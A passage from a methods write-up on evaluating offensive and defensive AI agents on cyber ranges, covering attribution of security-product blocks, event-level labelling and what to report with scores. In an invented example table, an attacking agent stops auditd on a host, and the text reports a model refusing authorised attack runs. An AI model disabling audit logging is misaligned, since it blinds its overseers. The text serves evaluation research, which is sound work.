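In a range with active defences, a host record also includes the actions of security software. Prinos and Brush (2026) show in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* how much this can distort a result. They tested AI agents that defend a network by choosing rules for Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that detects and blocks attacks. NodeZero, an automated attacker, then attacked the eight-host network. Defender also blocks attacks on its own, mainly by restricting accounts it flags as compromised, and the agents could not control this.

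Defender logged 4,758 blocks across 16 attacks after the agents had begun to choose rules, but only 51 of them (1.1%) came from rules that an agent had chosen. Crediting the agent with every block would have measured Microsoft's product rather than the agent. The agent-chosen share ranged from none to 71% across trials, though the trial with 71% had only seven blocks.

The 1.1% is probably too low, because when one process triggers these rules repeatedly, Defender reports it only once an hour. But not every block by the agents' rules stopped an attack. Normal Windows activity caused most of the triggers of one rule, which is meant to prevent password theft from `lsass.exe`. Prinos and Brush had to check which process had triggered each block to find this out.

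Defender's log was also incomplete. NodeZero detected that 15 actions had been prevented, but Defender's log had no matching block within five minutes for two of them. The sample is too small to give a reliable loss rate, but the missing blocks are a reason to record attacks from both the attacker's and the defender's side. Rule-based blocks are reported hourly, so their timestamps are unsuitable for matching events to tool calls.

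Defender also behaved differently from one day to the next. Its automatic account blocks rose from 111 to 991 between two attacks two days apart, neither of which had agent-chosen rules. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs made Defender so aggressive that several attacks in a row produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush later cleared these alerts, released isolated machines and reset risk scores between runs.

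An evaluator of attacking agents faces the same problem in reverse. If the defences become stricter during a series of runs, a model tested on the last day may score lower than an equally capable model tested on the first. Restoring the virtual machines doesn't clear alerts and risk scores that the security product keeps in the cloud. The evaluator should clear these before every run, alternate between models instead of finishing one model's runs before starting the next, and repeat a scripted attack at intervals to check whether the defences have changed.

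Turning off the automatic blocking would make the results easier to interpret but the network less realistic. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the agent's effects alongside the product's, and switching parts off in separate tests. This requires a label on each action in the event log showing what caused it.

### Labelling single events

The simplest label, such as "compromised", applies to a whole run or host. It is quick to assign but leaves out most of what the record contains. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) examines OpTC, a public dataset that records attacks on a simulated company network but does not label individual events. Two earlier studies had each labelled every network connection from a compromised host as malicious, more than 21,600 connections per study. A compromised machine still checks for updates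 and serves its normal users, so some of the connections labelled malicious are harmless, and a detector can get credit for flagging them.

In *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, a February 2026 workshop paper, Cai, Wang and colleagues argue for labelling single events or single entities, such as processes and files. Each labelled item needs a stable identifier and a time, and can have several ATT&CK techniques. In their dataset, they label only entities that take direct part in an attack step. They leave out entities that the attack only affected, because including them would make the boundary of the attack unclear.

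Their results show why the level of detail in the labels matters. In one of their two attacks, the detection system MAGIC found all 20 malicious entities but also flagged 24,843 harmless ones. Its alarm would count as correct if the whole run had a single label, but labels for each entity show that fewer than one in a thousand of the entities it flagged were malicious.

Cai and colleagues could take their labels from the script that ran the attack. An AI agent has no such script, so the evaluator has to build the labels from the matched events. Labeling events is safer than labeling processes, because a web server process can handle an exploit and a normal visitor within the same second. With event labels, the evaluator can attribute the exploit's connection and the shell that followed to the agent without including the visitor's request.

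A practical set of labels is agent, range defences, other known activity and unassigned. The evaluator also writes down the reason for each agent label, such as the process lineage or a matching connection. A second person can label a sample without seeing the first person's labels. Yang and colleagues similarly compared labels from fixed rules with independent manual labels and resolved the differences before their analysis.

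Labels have to be for the same unit as the score. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) had to exclude several public datasets from its comparison, some because they labelled only whole graphs while the comparison scored processes. An evaluator can avoid this problem by labelling events, since event labels are easy to combine into labels for processes, hosts or runs but often can't be recovered from them.

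### What to publish with a score

A reader who sees only "8 of 11 runs succeeded" can't tell whether the host record supports it. Grading can change a score too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists inconsistent automated judges, fragile matching rules and changing ground truth as sources of variation. A short table next to the score would answer most questions. The entries here are invented:

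| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 8 successes in 11 counted runs |
| Excluded runs | 1 of 12, because a target failed to start; the rate over all 12 would be 67–75% |
| Collectors | Name, version and file hash of each collector, with the kernel version of each host |
| Rules | The full audit rules, eBPF policies and Sysmon configuration, with hashes |
| Event loss | None missing in 50,000 program starts at 400 per second; one two-second gap on the web server in run 7 |
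| Clock error | At most 0.03 seconds on any host |
| Incomplete records | Run 9, after the agent stopped auditd on the second host |
| Labels | The written rule for each label, and how often two people agreed |
| Unresolved disagreements | 2 claimed steps with no host record |

A report should say why runs were excluded as well as how many, because whether to exclude a run depends on what is being measured. Liu and colleagues left 12 runs out of their results for Claude Opus 4.7 because the model had refused to attack the target. That is sensible for measuring what the model can do when it tries, but an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed with the model needs to include the refusals in the total. Their software also records how each run ended, such as with a timeout, a login failure or the step limit being reached, which helps separate the agent's failures from infrastructure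 faults.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes two measures that would make such tables easier to compare. The first is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the second is whether each action is recorded in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that lists every database request but omits the queries would score well on the first and badly on the second. For a host record, the second could be the share of program starts logged with complete arguments, user IDs and a known parent.

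Raw logs are the best evidence, but they can be too large to publish. Chen and colleagues plan to release their code, results and file hashes without the raw recordings, so readers can check the calculations but can't repeat the processing from the start. Raw logs from a cyber range also reveal flags, canary files and working attack routes, which future models could learn from. The evaluator can publish a hash of each log with the score and give an outside reviewer access to the files, so the reviewer can confirm that nobody has changed them since the evaluator published the hashes.
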